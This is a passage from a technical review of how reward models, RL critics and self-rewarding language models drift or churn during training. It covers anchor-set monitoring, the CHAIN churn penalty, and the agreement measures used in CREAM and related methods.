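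Christian and colleagues also compared the order of the tokens at each snapshot with the final order. By step 4,000, tau was about 0.75 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma, so roughly one pair of tokens in eight and one in thirteen were still in the opposite order from the final ranking. Many tokens were therefore still changing places after the average gap had settled. Tau always ends at 1 because the last snapshot is compared with itself, so it shows when a model settles but not how far it has moved from its starting point.

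More data reduced the final gap between Llama and Gemma. The researchers trained further models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preferences from a different collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 preferences to largely remove the gap. Even that wasn't enough for a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data and, if anything, widened.

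The gap was also striking in a pair of Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. That seems to contradict the finding about data quantity, but these models were trained with a different method, which is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its values. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

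### What the trajectories can establish

The matched design makes this stronger evidence than a single model's history would be. Both models were trained on the same preferences, so the preferences can't explain why they ended up different. The base models can explain it, since Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to the words before any reward training. The split appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that they checked, from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

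*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found similar timing in policies. The researchers gave language models the same short scenarios at evenly spaced checkpoints, including one where a speaker has to comment on a friend's bad cake. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind. Across eight combinations of base model, preference data and training method, the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The base model also seemed to affect the final result more than the data or the method did.

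It's harder to say whether the drift in the reward models was refinement. If it was, we would expect two models that learn from the same preferences to move towards each other, as these did. But there is no label for whether "love" should rank above "freedom". When the two final models put a pair of words in opposite orders, at least one of them must differ from the order human judges would have given, and we can't tell which from the scores. The flat stretch after the first third doesn't show that the drift was refinement either, since a model can settle on the wrong ranking.

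The charts also don't show what happened before the first snapshot, taken after 16,000 comparisons, when change may have been fastest. They cover only one prompt and small models. The researchers froze the base model's weights and trained only a small set of added ones. Training every weight might remove more of the inherited difference, but they didn't test this.

Reward models also mostly score whole paragraphs, and only a small share of their inputs are one-word answers. Some results suggest that single tokens are strange inputs for these models. By the end of training, the Llama model's top answer to the "greatest thing" question was "groot", and Qwen's was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently part of the word "merchantability" from software licences. However, the 2025 study also used an automated search to find high-scoring answers several tokens long, and these followed the same general patterns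 as the single tokens.

Some evidence also suggests that the difference extends to the scores that affect a policy most. Among the ten released reward models, the 10 highest-scoring tokens included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

### Choosing the anchors

An exhaustive search is possible only for very short answers. For longer answers, someone has to choose the anchors, and that choice determines which kinds of drift show up.

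The anchors should cover a range of scores, but they needn't represent every input the component will see. Exam designers similarly put a shared set of questions into two versions of a test to make the results comparable. Sinharay and Holland (2006), in *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating*, found that shared questions with a narrower spread of difficulty than the full test seemed to work as well as a miniature copy of it. This suggests that anchors with a limited spread can detect a shift of the whole scale. A reward model still needs plenty of anchors among its highest scores, because training pushes the policy towards them.

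Pairs of answers with nearly equal scores are the anchors most sensitive to drift. A small drift can reverse the order of two answers whose scores differ by 0.05, while a pair that differs by 3 will keep its order through a much larger drift. But noise can also reverse close pairs, so a developer should count reversals separately for close pairs and clear ones.

Scores for rare but serious cases need to be reported separately. Suppose 10 of 200 anchors are answers that give dangerous medical advice, and their scores all rise by 1. The overall mean rises by only 0.05. If instead the order of those ten reverses completely and nothing else changes, 45 of 19,900 pairs flip, and tau is still above 0.995. Reporting the ten separately would make either change obvious. Li found a similar effect when monitoring a product's quality. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline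 confined to one topic, but one that pooled all topics never did.

Pooling can also make opposite errors cancel. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models favoured sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but stereotypical ones about gender and profession. As a result, their overall bias scores were close to zero.

Some anchors can test for a particular weakness. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. It rewrites the preferred answer by fixed rules to remove surface features, such as formatting or padding, while keeping its content. Suppose the original scores 2, the rejected answer 1 and the rewrite 0.8. The rewrite has turned the preferred answer's lead of 1 into a deficit of 0.2, so the reward model was relying on presentation.

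To correct training, they rescore these pairs as the reward model learns and give less weight to examples where presentation matters most. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, from 69.0% to 73.1%. When they computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy fell to 66.4%. The reliance on presentation develops during training, so a check at the start is a poor guide to later checkpoints. Their pairs come from the training data, so an anchor set of this kind would need prompts not used in training.

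The number of anchors matters most when the drift is small. Li tested a change of judge that moved average scores by at most 0.072. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 new answers, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each of two datasets. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every 5 new answers, it detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other.

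*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded preferences, with learned thresholds between the grades. In some runs, the thresholds moved in distinct phases and the scores became less reliable during each transition, so the researchers excluded those checkpoints from their evaluation. A change that appears at one checkpoint and is gone by the next is not drift, but telling the two apart requires closely spaced checkpoints.

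### How leakage and narrow coverage hide drift

If anchors leak into the training data, the component can learn the right scores for them while drifting on other inputs. This makes public test sets risky anchors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that the Skywork preferences were selected to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks. A model trained on them could look steady on a benchmark while drifting elsewhere. Anchors also become part of training if a developer keeps whichever checkpoint does best on them, even if the component is never trained on them directly.

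Fresh samples avoid some of these problems. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people review about 300 new examples a week. The sample always has the same mix of outcomes, so that weeks are comparable, and is weighted towards newer products, where drift is most likely. Reviewers also found unusual problems that the drift statistics had missed. The reviewed examples are then added to the judge's retraining data, after which they can't serve as anchors.

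Narrow coverage is harder to fix, because a fixed set of answers can miss the ones a new policy will write. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study attempts to remove a known bias from a reward model, such as scoring long answers too highly. They prove that three different outcomes can look identical on a fixed set of test answers: the bias has gone, it has moved to another feature, or the correction has gone too far and made the results worse. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

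They trained a small language model against a reward model with an added penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Anchors chosen to check for length bias would have shown only that the penalty worked.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can tell the three outcomes apart by also testing on answers from the newly trained policies and tracking several features at once. For an anchor set, this means periodically adding some of the policy's recent answers. The developer can score these additions with every saved checkpoint, so that the new answers have a full history, and keep the original anchors as a separate series. Labels may need renewing too. Li points out that if people's standards change, a gap between the judge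 and the old labels no longer shows that the judge has drifted.

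## How much a critic changes on states it was not trained on

An anchor set shows how far a component has moved between two checkpoints, which may be thousands of updates apart. Churn, the side effect of a single update on inputs outside its training batch, is a much finer measure. Tang and Berseth define it as

C(θ, θ′) = (1 / |B_ref|) Σ d( f_θ′(x̄), f_θ(x̄) )

Here θ and θ′ are the network's weights before and after the update, f is its output, and d is a distance, such as the absolute difference. The sum is over the inputs x̄ in a reference batch, B_ref, which shares no items with the training batch. Value churn is churn in a critic's outputs, and policy churn is churn in a policy's outputs.

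In practice, Tang and Berseth draw both batches at random from the replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience. Their experiments on simplified Atari games use batches of 32 and a buffer of 500,000 items, so the two batches share an item in only about one of every 500 updates. They draw a new reference batch each time, so the result is an average over the states in the buffer and doesn't track any one state over time.

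### Why an update spreads

The size of the side effect follows from two steps of calculus. Take a training input x and a reference input x̄. For a small change in the weights,

Q_θ′(x̄) − Q_θ(x̄) ≈ ∇Q(x̄) · (θ′ − θ)

The gradient ∇Q(x̄) lists how much the critic's output for x̄ would change for a small change in each weight. A temporal-difference update moves the weights by

θ′ − θ = η δ(x) ∇Q(x)

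where η is the step size and δ(x) is the temporal-difference error, the target minus the current estimate. Substituting the second line into the first gives

change at x̄ ≈ η × [ ∇Q(x̄) · ∇Q(x) ] × δ(x)

The term in brackets is the gradient overlap. It is large when the outputs for the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they depend on different weights. So an error at one state spreads to another in proportion to this overlap.

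Suppose a critic for the corridor has two weights. It estimates square 3 as w₁, square 2 as 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂, and square 1 as w₂. Square 3 has an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.8 with square 2, and 0 with square 1. If the error at square 3 is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, an update on square 3 raises its estimate by 0.05 and the estimate for square 2 by 0.04, and leaves the estimate for square 1 unchanged. A table has a separate entry for each square, so the overlap between different squares is always 0 and there is no churn.

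The same overlap lets a network generalise. The extra 0.04 improves square 2's estimate if it was also too low, but adds an error if it was already right. The approximation assumes plain gradient descent and gets worse as updates get larger. With a full batch, the changes from all the training items are averaged, so they can partly cancel.

A reward model churns in much the same way. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a training comparison changes the score of some other answer by about

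η × (1 − p) × (overlap with the preferred answer − overlap with the rejected one)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the human's choice. Answers that resemble the preferred one rise and answers that resemble the rejected one fall, and the effect is strongest when the model was most surprised.

### One update changes the best action in a tenth of states

Churn is larger than most researchers expected. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that have a critic but no separate policy network. Such an agent usually takes its greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. The agents also keep a target network, an older copy of the critic. When that copy was exactly one update old, they counted how often the two networks' greedy actions differed on states from the replay buffer.

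Across 15 Atari games, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for the agent DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. DoubleDQN makes about ten million updates in a full run, so the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. Late in training, after scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

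They then removed possible causes one at a time. The agents weren't mainly switching between buttons with the same effect, which Atari games often have. Near-ties between actions explained more of the churn, since an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest reduced it substantially.

In one test, the researchers continued training a copy of a well-trained agent on data from a frozen policy, so the states no longer changed. Churn stayed high. In a second test, they also replaced the critic's self-generated targets with Monte Carlo returns, so the targets no longer changed either, and churn remained at a similar level. High churn is therefore not evidence that the critic's objective is moving, since churn is about as high when the objective is fixed.

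It fell sharply only when Schaul and colleagues froze every layer except the last, which leaves a linear critic. They conclude that the most likely cause is the combination of noisy updates and a deep network, in which any update can affect every state.

Many of the changes are harmless. In Catch, a toy game where the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, the late changes occurred mostly in states where several actions were equally good. When the ball is near the top of the screen, for instance, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves first.

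### Churn as exploration

Agents of this kind usually take a random action a small share of the time, here 1%, to keep exploring. Schaul and colleagues set that share to zero after the first 2% of training, and DoubleDQN still did well in many games. They propose that churn provided the exploration instead. If the critic's highest-rated action changes in a tenth of states at every update, the agent will try many different behaviours while mostly choosing actions that the critic rates as nearly the best.

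In a test of this, the agent acted with the target network, which changed only once every 7,500 updates. This removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour but not from its learning. Performance sometimes fell, and it collapsed in most games when the agent also stopped taking random actions.

That is good evidence that churn can help, but not that the agents needed so much of it. A separate copy of the critic, refreshed about every 1,000 updates and used only for acting, kept most of the benefit. R2D2 also depended more on random actions, and its exploration seemed to suffer in half the games without them.

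### The chain effect

In actor-critic methods, the critic and the policy both churn, and each learns from the other. Suppose churn causes the corridor critic's earlier fault, in which the value of going up from square 2 rises to 0.91 and the policy switches to going up. The critic's target for going down from square 1 depends on what the policy does next in square 2, so this target rises from 0.81 to 0.82. The critic now trains towards a wrong value for square 1, which causes more churn. The agent also spends more time in squares 1 and 2, which changes its training data.

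Value churn alters the policy's next update, and policy churn alters the critic's next target, so errors can accumulate and amplify one another. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect. They derive the extra terms that churn adds to each update but do not determine how those terms behave over a long run.

The cycle can also weaken a safeguard in PPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of an action, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. The limit applies only to states in the current batch. If earlier updates have raised a probability to 1.15 times its old value, and churn from a later batch multiplies it by 1.1, the probability is now 1.27 times its old value, and PPO does not detect that it has passed the limit.

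### The CHAIN penalty

To reduce churn, Tang and Berseth add a penalty to the critic's loss:

L_QC = average over B_ref of ( Q_θt(x̄) − Q_θt−1(x̄) )²

CHAIN (Churn Approximated Reduction) penalizes the squared difference between the critic's current output and its output one update earlier, on a batch that the critic isn't otherwise training on. It applies a similar penalty to the policy. The method is approximate because the ideal penalty would apply to the weights after the next update, which don't exist yet. An automatic version sets the strength of the penalty in proportion to the ordinary loss.

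CHAIN reduced churn in every type of agent tested, but its effect on performance varied. It clearly improved DoubleDQN in five simplified Atari games. For PPO, the policy penalty helped most with large networks. With networks four times as wide and 10 million steps of training on simulated robots, CHAIN raised PPO's average return from 3,014 to 4,917 on a four-legged robot, from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid, and from 3,795 to 4,668 on a two-legged walker.

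Each penalty was also tried with IQL, a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded data. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze.

| Maze | IQL | With policy penalty | With value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 77.00 | 84.44 | 83.33 |
| umaze-diverse | 54.25 | 62.50 | 71.67 |
| medium-play | 65.75 | 72.50 | 70.00 |
| medium-diverse | 73.75 | 76.67 | 66.67 |
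| large-play | 42.00 | 50.00 | 43.33 |
| large-diverse | 30.25 | 26.67 | 31.67 |

Each penalty raised the score in five mazes and lowered it in one. The policy penalty lowered it on large-diverse, from 30.25 for plain IQL to 26.67. The standard errors on those two scores are about 4 points each, so the loss could easily be chance. The gains are also uncertain. No difference in the table is as large as two standard errors, so the consistency across mazes is better evidence than any single row.

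IQL's critic never uses the policy's actions, so value churn and policy churn can't reinforce each other in a cycle. If the gains are real, they came from reducing churn itself, not from breaking that cycle.

With TD3 and SAC, two actor-critic methods for controlling robots, the policy penalty often helped but the value penalty helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth offer two hypotheses for this. First, the critic affects behaviour only through the policy, which acts on the environment directly. Second, the critic's targets come from a slow copy of itself that moves 0.5% of the way toward the live weights at each step, which already filters out much of the churn. If the live weights jump and then jump back at the next update, the copy moves by only about 0.5% of the jump. DoubleDQN is consistent with the first hypothesis, since it has no separate policy and any value churn can change its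 actions immediately. Using both penalties together did not easily improve results further.

A lower learning rate also reduces churn, but it slows useful learning. Halving TD3's rate cut its final return from 4,059 to 2,775 on the two-legged walker, and dividing it by ten cut the return to 1,314. Tang and Berseth conclude that churn has to be addressed separately. Their results for DoubleDQN are less clear, because halving its rate improved the score in both games they tried, from 15.1 to 19.3 in Asterix and from 49.2 to 55.8 in Freeway.

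### Churn and the ability to keep learning

A network that trains on a series of tasks often gets worse at learning new ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) links this to the gradient overlaps. The overlaps between all pairs of inputs form a matrix, the neural tangent kernel, whose rank is the number of independent ways in which updates can change the outputs. For a table with three squares, the rank is 3. If a network's gradients for all three squares point in the same direction, the rank is 1, and no update can change the output for one square without changing the others.

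They argue that each task teaches the network to treat many inputs alike, which lowers the rank. The next task then starts with larger overlaps, so every update causes more churn and learning becomes less stable. Reducing churn pushes the overlaps between different inputs towards zero and should keep the rank from falling.

One study added a churn penalty to PPO and trained it on sequences of five levels in each of 16 ProcGen video games. Its total score across the games was 101.8, compared with 55.0 for plain PPO and 77.3 for the best competing method. Restarting from a new network at every level gave only 70.8, which suggests that plasticity also declines within a single level. A quarter of the gain over plain PPO came from one game, Starpilot, because the total adds raw scores and Starpilot's are high, but the method beat plain PPO in the other 15 games too.

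The churn-reducing method did less well on some other tasks. On a sequence of pole-balancing tasks it scored 160, compared with 62 for plain PPO and 266 for a method that keeps weights near their starting values. Learning was also slow at first on driving an underpowered car up a hill, a task that needs a lot of exploration. Tang and colleagues suggest that reducing churn may slow the spread of exploratory behaviour from one state to another, which agrees with Schaul and colleagues' finding that churn can help an agent explore.

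Later results suggest that falling rank doesn't explain all plasticity loss. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the kernel's rank in ten settings with changing tasks, and plain PPO lost rank only in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In a simulated running robot, the rank depended mostly on the task. Falling rank may well explain some cases, but a monitor that relied on it would miss others.

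*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes a different remedy, a network that mixes a fixed pathway with a learned one. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) reweights the training samples without changing the kernel. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses the difference between successive policies to gauge how quickly the learning problem is changing, and does not try to reduce that difference.

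### Total movement and net movement

A critic can have high churn without drifting. Suppose its estimate for a state changes ten times, alternately rising and falling by 1. The total movement is 10, but the net movement is 0 because the estimate ends where it began. If the estimate instead rises by 0.1 ten times, the total and net movement are both 1. Average churn is ten times higher in the first case, but the estimate has drifted only in the second.

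For a state x over k updates, the two quantities are

total = Σ | Q_t+1(x) − Q_t(x) |, summed over the k updates

net = Q_k(x) − Q_0(x)

It makes sense to report both net and total movement, for the same states and the same stretch of training, because their ratio helps distinguish steady drift from random movement. If every step goes in the same direction, the size of the net movement equals the total. If steps of equal size go up or down at random, the net movement after k updates is typically about √k steps, while the total is k steps. After 10,000 such updates, the net would be around 1% of the total. A much higher share suggests that something is pushing the estimate in one direction. A large net movement still matters when the ratio is low, since a random walk can also take a critic far from where it started.

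Existing measurements suggest that much of the movement cancels out. In R2D2, about 6% of greedy actions change per update, or an average of six changes per state over 100 updates. But when Schaul and colleagues compared policies 100 updates apart, the greedy action generally differed in only 20% to 60% of states, hardly more than for policies 20 updates apart. Some levelling off is inevitable because an action can only be the same or different, but random choices among the agent's 18 actions would differ in 94% of states. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the changes affect only some of the states.

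Tang and Berseth compared TD3 and SAC critics with their own earlier versions, from up to 50 updates before. The average absolute difference grew at first and then levelled off, so some later changes must have undone earlier ones. The average signed difference stayed close to zero because increases in some states offset decreases in others. A monitor should therefore take the absolute value of each state's net change before averaging. Otherwise, a critic that raised half its values by 1 and lowered the other half by 1 would appear not to have changed.

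Fifty updates is also too short to reveal slow drift. An estimate that rises by 0.00001 per update moves by only 0.0005 over fifty updates, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, but it moves by 10 over a million. Detecting this drift requires evaluating the same states at widely separated checkpoints, which an anchor set makes possible. Total movement, however, needs frequent measurement. An estimate that alternates between +1 and −1 appears constant if it is measured only at every second update. Because the total depends on the measurement interval, the two should be reported together.

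It is also hard to tell whether a critic's net movement is large. One possible yardstick is the disagreement between two critics trained side by side on the same data, which many agents already have. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026), which studies why separate training runs produce different policies, uses this disagreement to estimate how much critics from separate runs would disagree. If a critic's net movement is smaller than its disagreement with the other critic, the movement may be due only to randomness in training.

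### The direction of the movement

Total and net movement don't show whether a critic moved towards the right values. Suppose an update on square 3 raises a critic's value for square 1 from 0.17, which is correct for the coin-tossing agent, to 0.21. This churn is refinement if the agent now always goes down, but a new error if it is still tossing coins. The measured churn is 0.04 in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the critic's values with the returns the policy actually gets.

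The critic's values alone are not enough to judge whether the policy has improved. Tang and Berseth found that policy churn in TD3 and SAC tended to move the policy towards actions to which the critic assigned higher values, even in states outside the batch. They warn that this apparent improvement could be illusory because the critic is churning too.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) shows how such an illusion can arise in a small grid world with four rooms. PPO's critic generalised wrongly from the states it was training on and overestimated the value of other states. Its values later seemed to recover, but only because the policy had learned to avoid a room on the best route. A PPO variant that evaluated each policy for longer before moving on had less trouble with overestimation and found the best route.

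Low churn doesn't prove that a critic is good, since a frozen critic has none. Tang and Berseth trained IQL's critic fully, froze it, and only then trained a policy on it. This did worse than training the two together in five of the six mazes, and on large-diverse the score fell from 30.25 to 5.83. They found the result hard to explain, but guessed that the final critic still contained churn that had built up before they froze it.

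## Agreement between successive versions of a self-judging model

In some systems, the judge and the policy are the same network, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, built from Meta's Llama 2 70B. In each round, the model writes four answers to each prompt and grades them out of five, following written criteria such as relevance and clarity. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers form a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on thousands of these pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The updated model writes and grades the answers for the next round.

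Yuan and colleagues found that, before any training as a judge, their model ordered 65.1% of pairs the same way people did. Training it on example judgements chosen to match human rankings raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from human data, but the judge got slightly better with no new human labels. If a new judge gets 3% more of the pairs right than the old one, the two must disagree on at least 3% of them.

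### How CREAM measures agreement

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, used the previous version of the judge as a yardstick while training models of about 7 billion parameters. Models of this size are poor at grading answers against written criteria, so CREAM uses a different score:

r_t(x, y) = log π_t(y | x) − log π_0(y | x)

Here π_t is the current model and π_0 is the model before any training. This is the implicit reward, which comes from rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. An answer scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it.

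In each round, the current model writes five new answers to each prompt, and the current and previous versions both rank them. CREAM computes Kendall's tau between the two rankings and converts it to C = (τ + 1) / 2, which is the share of pairs in the same order. Suppose the current version ranks the answers A, B, C, D, E and the previous one ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Two of the ten pairs have flipped, so tau is 0.6 and agreement is 80%. But the rankings differ on both the best answer and the worst, the only two used in the training pair. Wang and colleagues therefore also report how often the two versions pick both the same best answer and the same worst answer.

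CREAM averages agreement over all the prompts and uses the result to soften the labels:

loss = C × loss(best preferred to worst) + (1 − C) × loss(worst preferred to best)

When C is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When C is 0.8, training pushes the model's probability that the best answer beats the worst towards 80% instead of 100%. When C is 0.5, it teaches the model to treat the two answers as equally good.

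### Agreement, ranking accuracy and results

Wang and colleagues compared CREAM with plain self-rewarding on Llama 3, using the implicit reward for both. M1 is the model before any self-rewarding, M2 is the model after one round, and M3 is the model after two. With plain self-rewarding, M1 and M2 put 39% of pairs in the same order, and M2 and M3 put 46% in the same order. With CREAM, the figures were 73% and 92%. M1 and M2 picked the same best and worst responses for 3% of prompts with plain self-rewarding and 19% with CREAM. For M2 and M3, the figures were 12% and 59%.

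Two random rankings of five answers would agree on 50% of pairs and give the same two picks 5% of the time. M1 and M2 therefore agreed less often than chance under plain self-rewarding. Wang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to noisy labels, but noise alone would only lower it to 50%, so something in the training was reversing the earlier rankings.

The table compares CREAM's agreement with average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and maths questions.

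| Model | Agreement with previous version, CREAM | Accuracy, CREAM | Accuracy, plain self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | – | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| M2 | 73% | 81.72% | 80.99% |
| M3 | 92% | 83.37% | 80.71% |
| M4 | 87% | 83.65% | 79.32% |
| M5 | 89% | 83.08% | 75.55% |
| M6 | 81% | 82.73% | 68.59% |

The method with higher agreement did much better, particularly in later rounds. But within a single run, agreement was a poor indicator of progress. From M3 to M4, CREAM's agreement fell while its accuracy rose slightly, and from M4 to M5 the reverse happened. Under plain self-rewarding, agreement rose from 39% to 46% while accuracy fell from 80.99% to 80.71%. These movements may be noise. The answers also change every round, so agreement could fall just because the later answers are closer in quality and harder to rank. Ranking a fixed anchor set alongside the new answers would help separate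 changes in the model's judging from changes in the answers.

Successive versions of CREAM's model agree partly because softer labels change the model less, and two versions that barely differ will agree. Smaller updates don't explain its accuracy, however. When Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary labels and cut the loss weight to a quarter, M3's accuracy reached only 81.32%.

The agreement figures are also inconsistent, as a breakdown by round gives 39% for CREAM's first comparison instead of 73%. Below 50%, the reversed label gets more weight, so training would favour the answers that the model had ranked worst. The lower figure may come from the first round of training, where the previous version is π_0. Because π_0's implicit rewards are all zero, CREAM ranks by plain likelihood instead, and the two rankings use different kinds of score.

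CREAM ranked pairs more accurately than plain self-rewarding, both on its own answers and on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. But its overall ranking accuracy was no higher than 70%, far below the 92% agreement between M2 and M3.

### From agreement to correctness

If two versions each rank 70% of pairs correctly and agree on 92%, both are wrong on 26% of pairs. Exactly one is right whenever they disagree, so the 8% of disagreements account for only 4 points of each version's 30% error. The other 26 points are shared errors, which make up 28% of the labels they agree on. Two judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would agree on only 58% of pairs, and 84% of their shared labels would be right. Agreement between successive versions of one model is weaker evidence that a label is right because they share almost all of their training and so are less likely to disagree.

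If every pair has a correct order, disagreement also limits accuracy. M1 and M2 disagreed on 61% of pairs, so their average accuracy over all the pairs could not have exceeded 69.5%, though the newer version may have made fewer of the errors.

CREAM reports that M3's accuracy was 83.37% with measured agreement and 81.29% with a constant chosen by hand, so the measurement seems to help. Giving each prompt its own value of C, instead of using the average, lowered accuracy to 82.24%. But it should have raised accuracy if agreement on a prompt showed that its label was reliable. Wang and colleagues suggest that estimates for single prompts are too noisy, which is plausible with only ten pairs each.

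Replacing the previous version with an external reward model with access to the correct answers made little difference to M2's average accuracy for Llama 3 (81.58%, compared with 81.72%). For the weaker Llama 2, it raised the average from 48.83% to 50.16%. The previous version seems to be a less useful reference when the model is a poor judge.

Successive versions of a self-judging model can agree perfectly even when they are wrong. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple form of self-rewarding in which the model scores each answer by the log of the probability it assigns to that answer. Each round trains the model until the change in the log-odds between two answers matches the difference in their scores. If the model is twice as likely to write a wrong answer as a right one, an exact update makes it 4 times as likely, and the next makes it 16 times as likely. The ranking never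 changes, so tau between versions stays at 1 while the error grows.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a shared bias that grew during training. In its third role, as a "meta-judge", the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer, and training makes the winning judgement more likely. The meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. As a result, the judge became more lenient, and its average score for answers from the original, unchanged model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

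The judge also improved in some respects. Its agreement with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 rose from 51.5% before self-rewarding to 58.6% after three rounds, then fell to 57.4% after the fourth. Its agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the gain did not last. The same training therefore produced both these improvements and a new bias. Measuring the judge's agreement with its previous version would have combined both effects in one number.

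### Two judges inside one model

A self-rewarding model that grades answers in writing also has an implicit reward, so a developer can compare two judges within a single checkpoint. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared them in Mistral 7B over three rounds of plain self-rewarding. The two judges chose different answers in 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected if one of them chose at random.

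On pairs from the previous round, this also compares versions. Training has already fitted the implicit reward to the previous judge's labels, so a disagreement usually means the current judge would label the pair differently from the previous one. Zhou and colleagues point out that the labels could change because the judge had improved or because it was still unreliable. The second explanation fits better here, since the written judge scored only about 50% on RewardBench.

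When the two judges agreed, their choice was more accurate than either judge's choices overall. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalized disagreement during training and used only pairs on which both judges agreed. After three rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. With plain self-rewarding, it stayed at about 10.7%.

Training two judges to agree makes their agreement less useful as a check, because they can learn the same mistake, such as a preference for long answers. In a version of Mistral that already followed instructions well, plain self-rewarding raised the unadjusted win rate from 16.1% to 28.4% while the answers nearly doubled in length. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0%. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a length penalty to the judge's scores in later rounds.

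*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each pair of answers by combining a reward model's current votes with the labels it gave the same pair earlier in training. The model votes eight times, with +1 for answer A and −1 for answer B. The method adds the average vote to the average of the earlier labels, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. For example, if the current vote is 5 to 3 for A, the average is 0.25. If one earlier label favoured A and three favoured B, their average is −0.5. The total is −0.25, so the new label is B.

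The accuracy of these labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. When Liang and colleagues removed the history, the model's average score on five benchmarks fell from 73.5 to 70.4. Removing the current votes instead lowered it to 72.3. Late in training, about 9.5% of the labels were still wrong, and finding them required human labels. The researchers also used human labels to select the training data, dropping pairs that the model already got right in all eight votes.

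### How far would two random seeds disagree?

Whether 80% agreement between versions is high or low depends on how much training varies by chance. Two runs on the same data can produce different judges if they use different random seeds, because the seed determines things like the order of the examples. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and scored the same answers with each. On a scale from 1 to 20, the scores for a typical preferred answer had a standard deviation of about 2.

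Some of this variation may come from harmless constant offsets, but these cancel in the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The variance of that gap averaged 2.37 on ordinary chat, a standard deviation of about 1.5, and 0.09 on reasoning questions. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 16% of seeds would reverse the order of a chat pair with an average gap of 1.5, and two seeds would disagree about 27% of the time. A baseline measured on one kind of question may therefore be quite wrong for another.

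Reward models with similar overall accuracy can still differ on specific parts of a benchmark. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), five reward models trained with different seeds varied by about 0.011 in their overall score on RewardBench 2, but by 0.072 on the part that tests near-ties. When all five runs used the same seed, the variation on near-ties fell to 0.008, so nearly all of it came from the seed rather than the hardware.

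Random seeds also affect policy models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated training on the same examples with three seeds and found that the models' agreement with Democratic positions typically varied by 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method. Such differences can build up in self-rewarding training because each run generates the data for its own next round.

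CREAM's results don't include a seed baseline. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the model in each round, with different learning rates, to test averaging the versions' rewards. They report only the accuracy of the resulting policies, but comparing how the three versions ranked the same answers would have given a rough idea of how much judges vary between runs.

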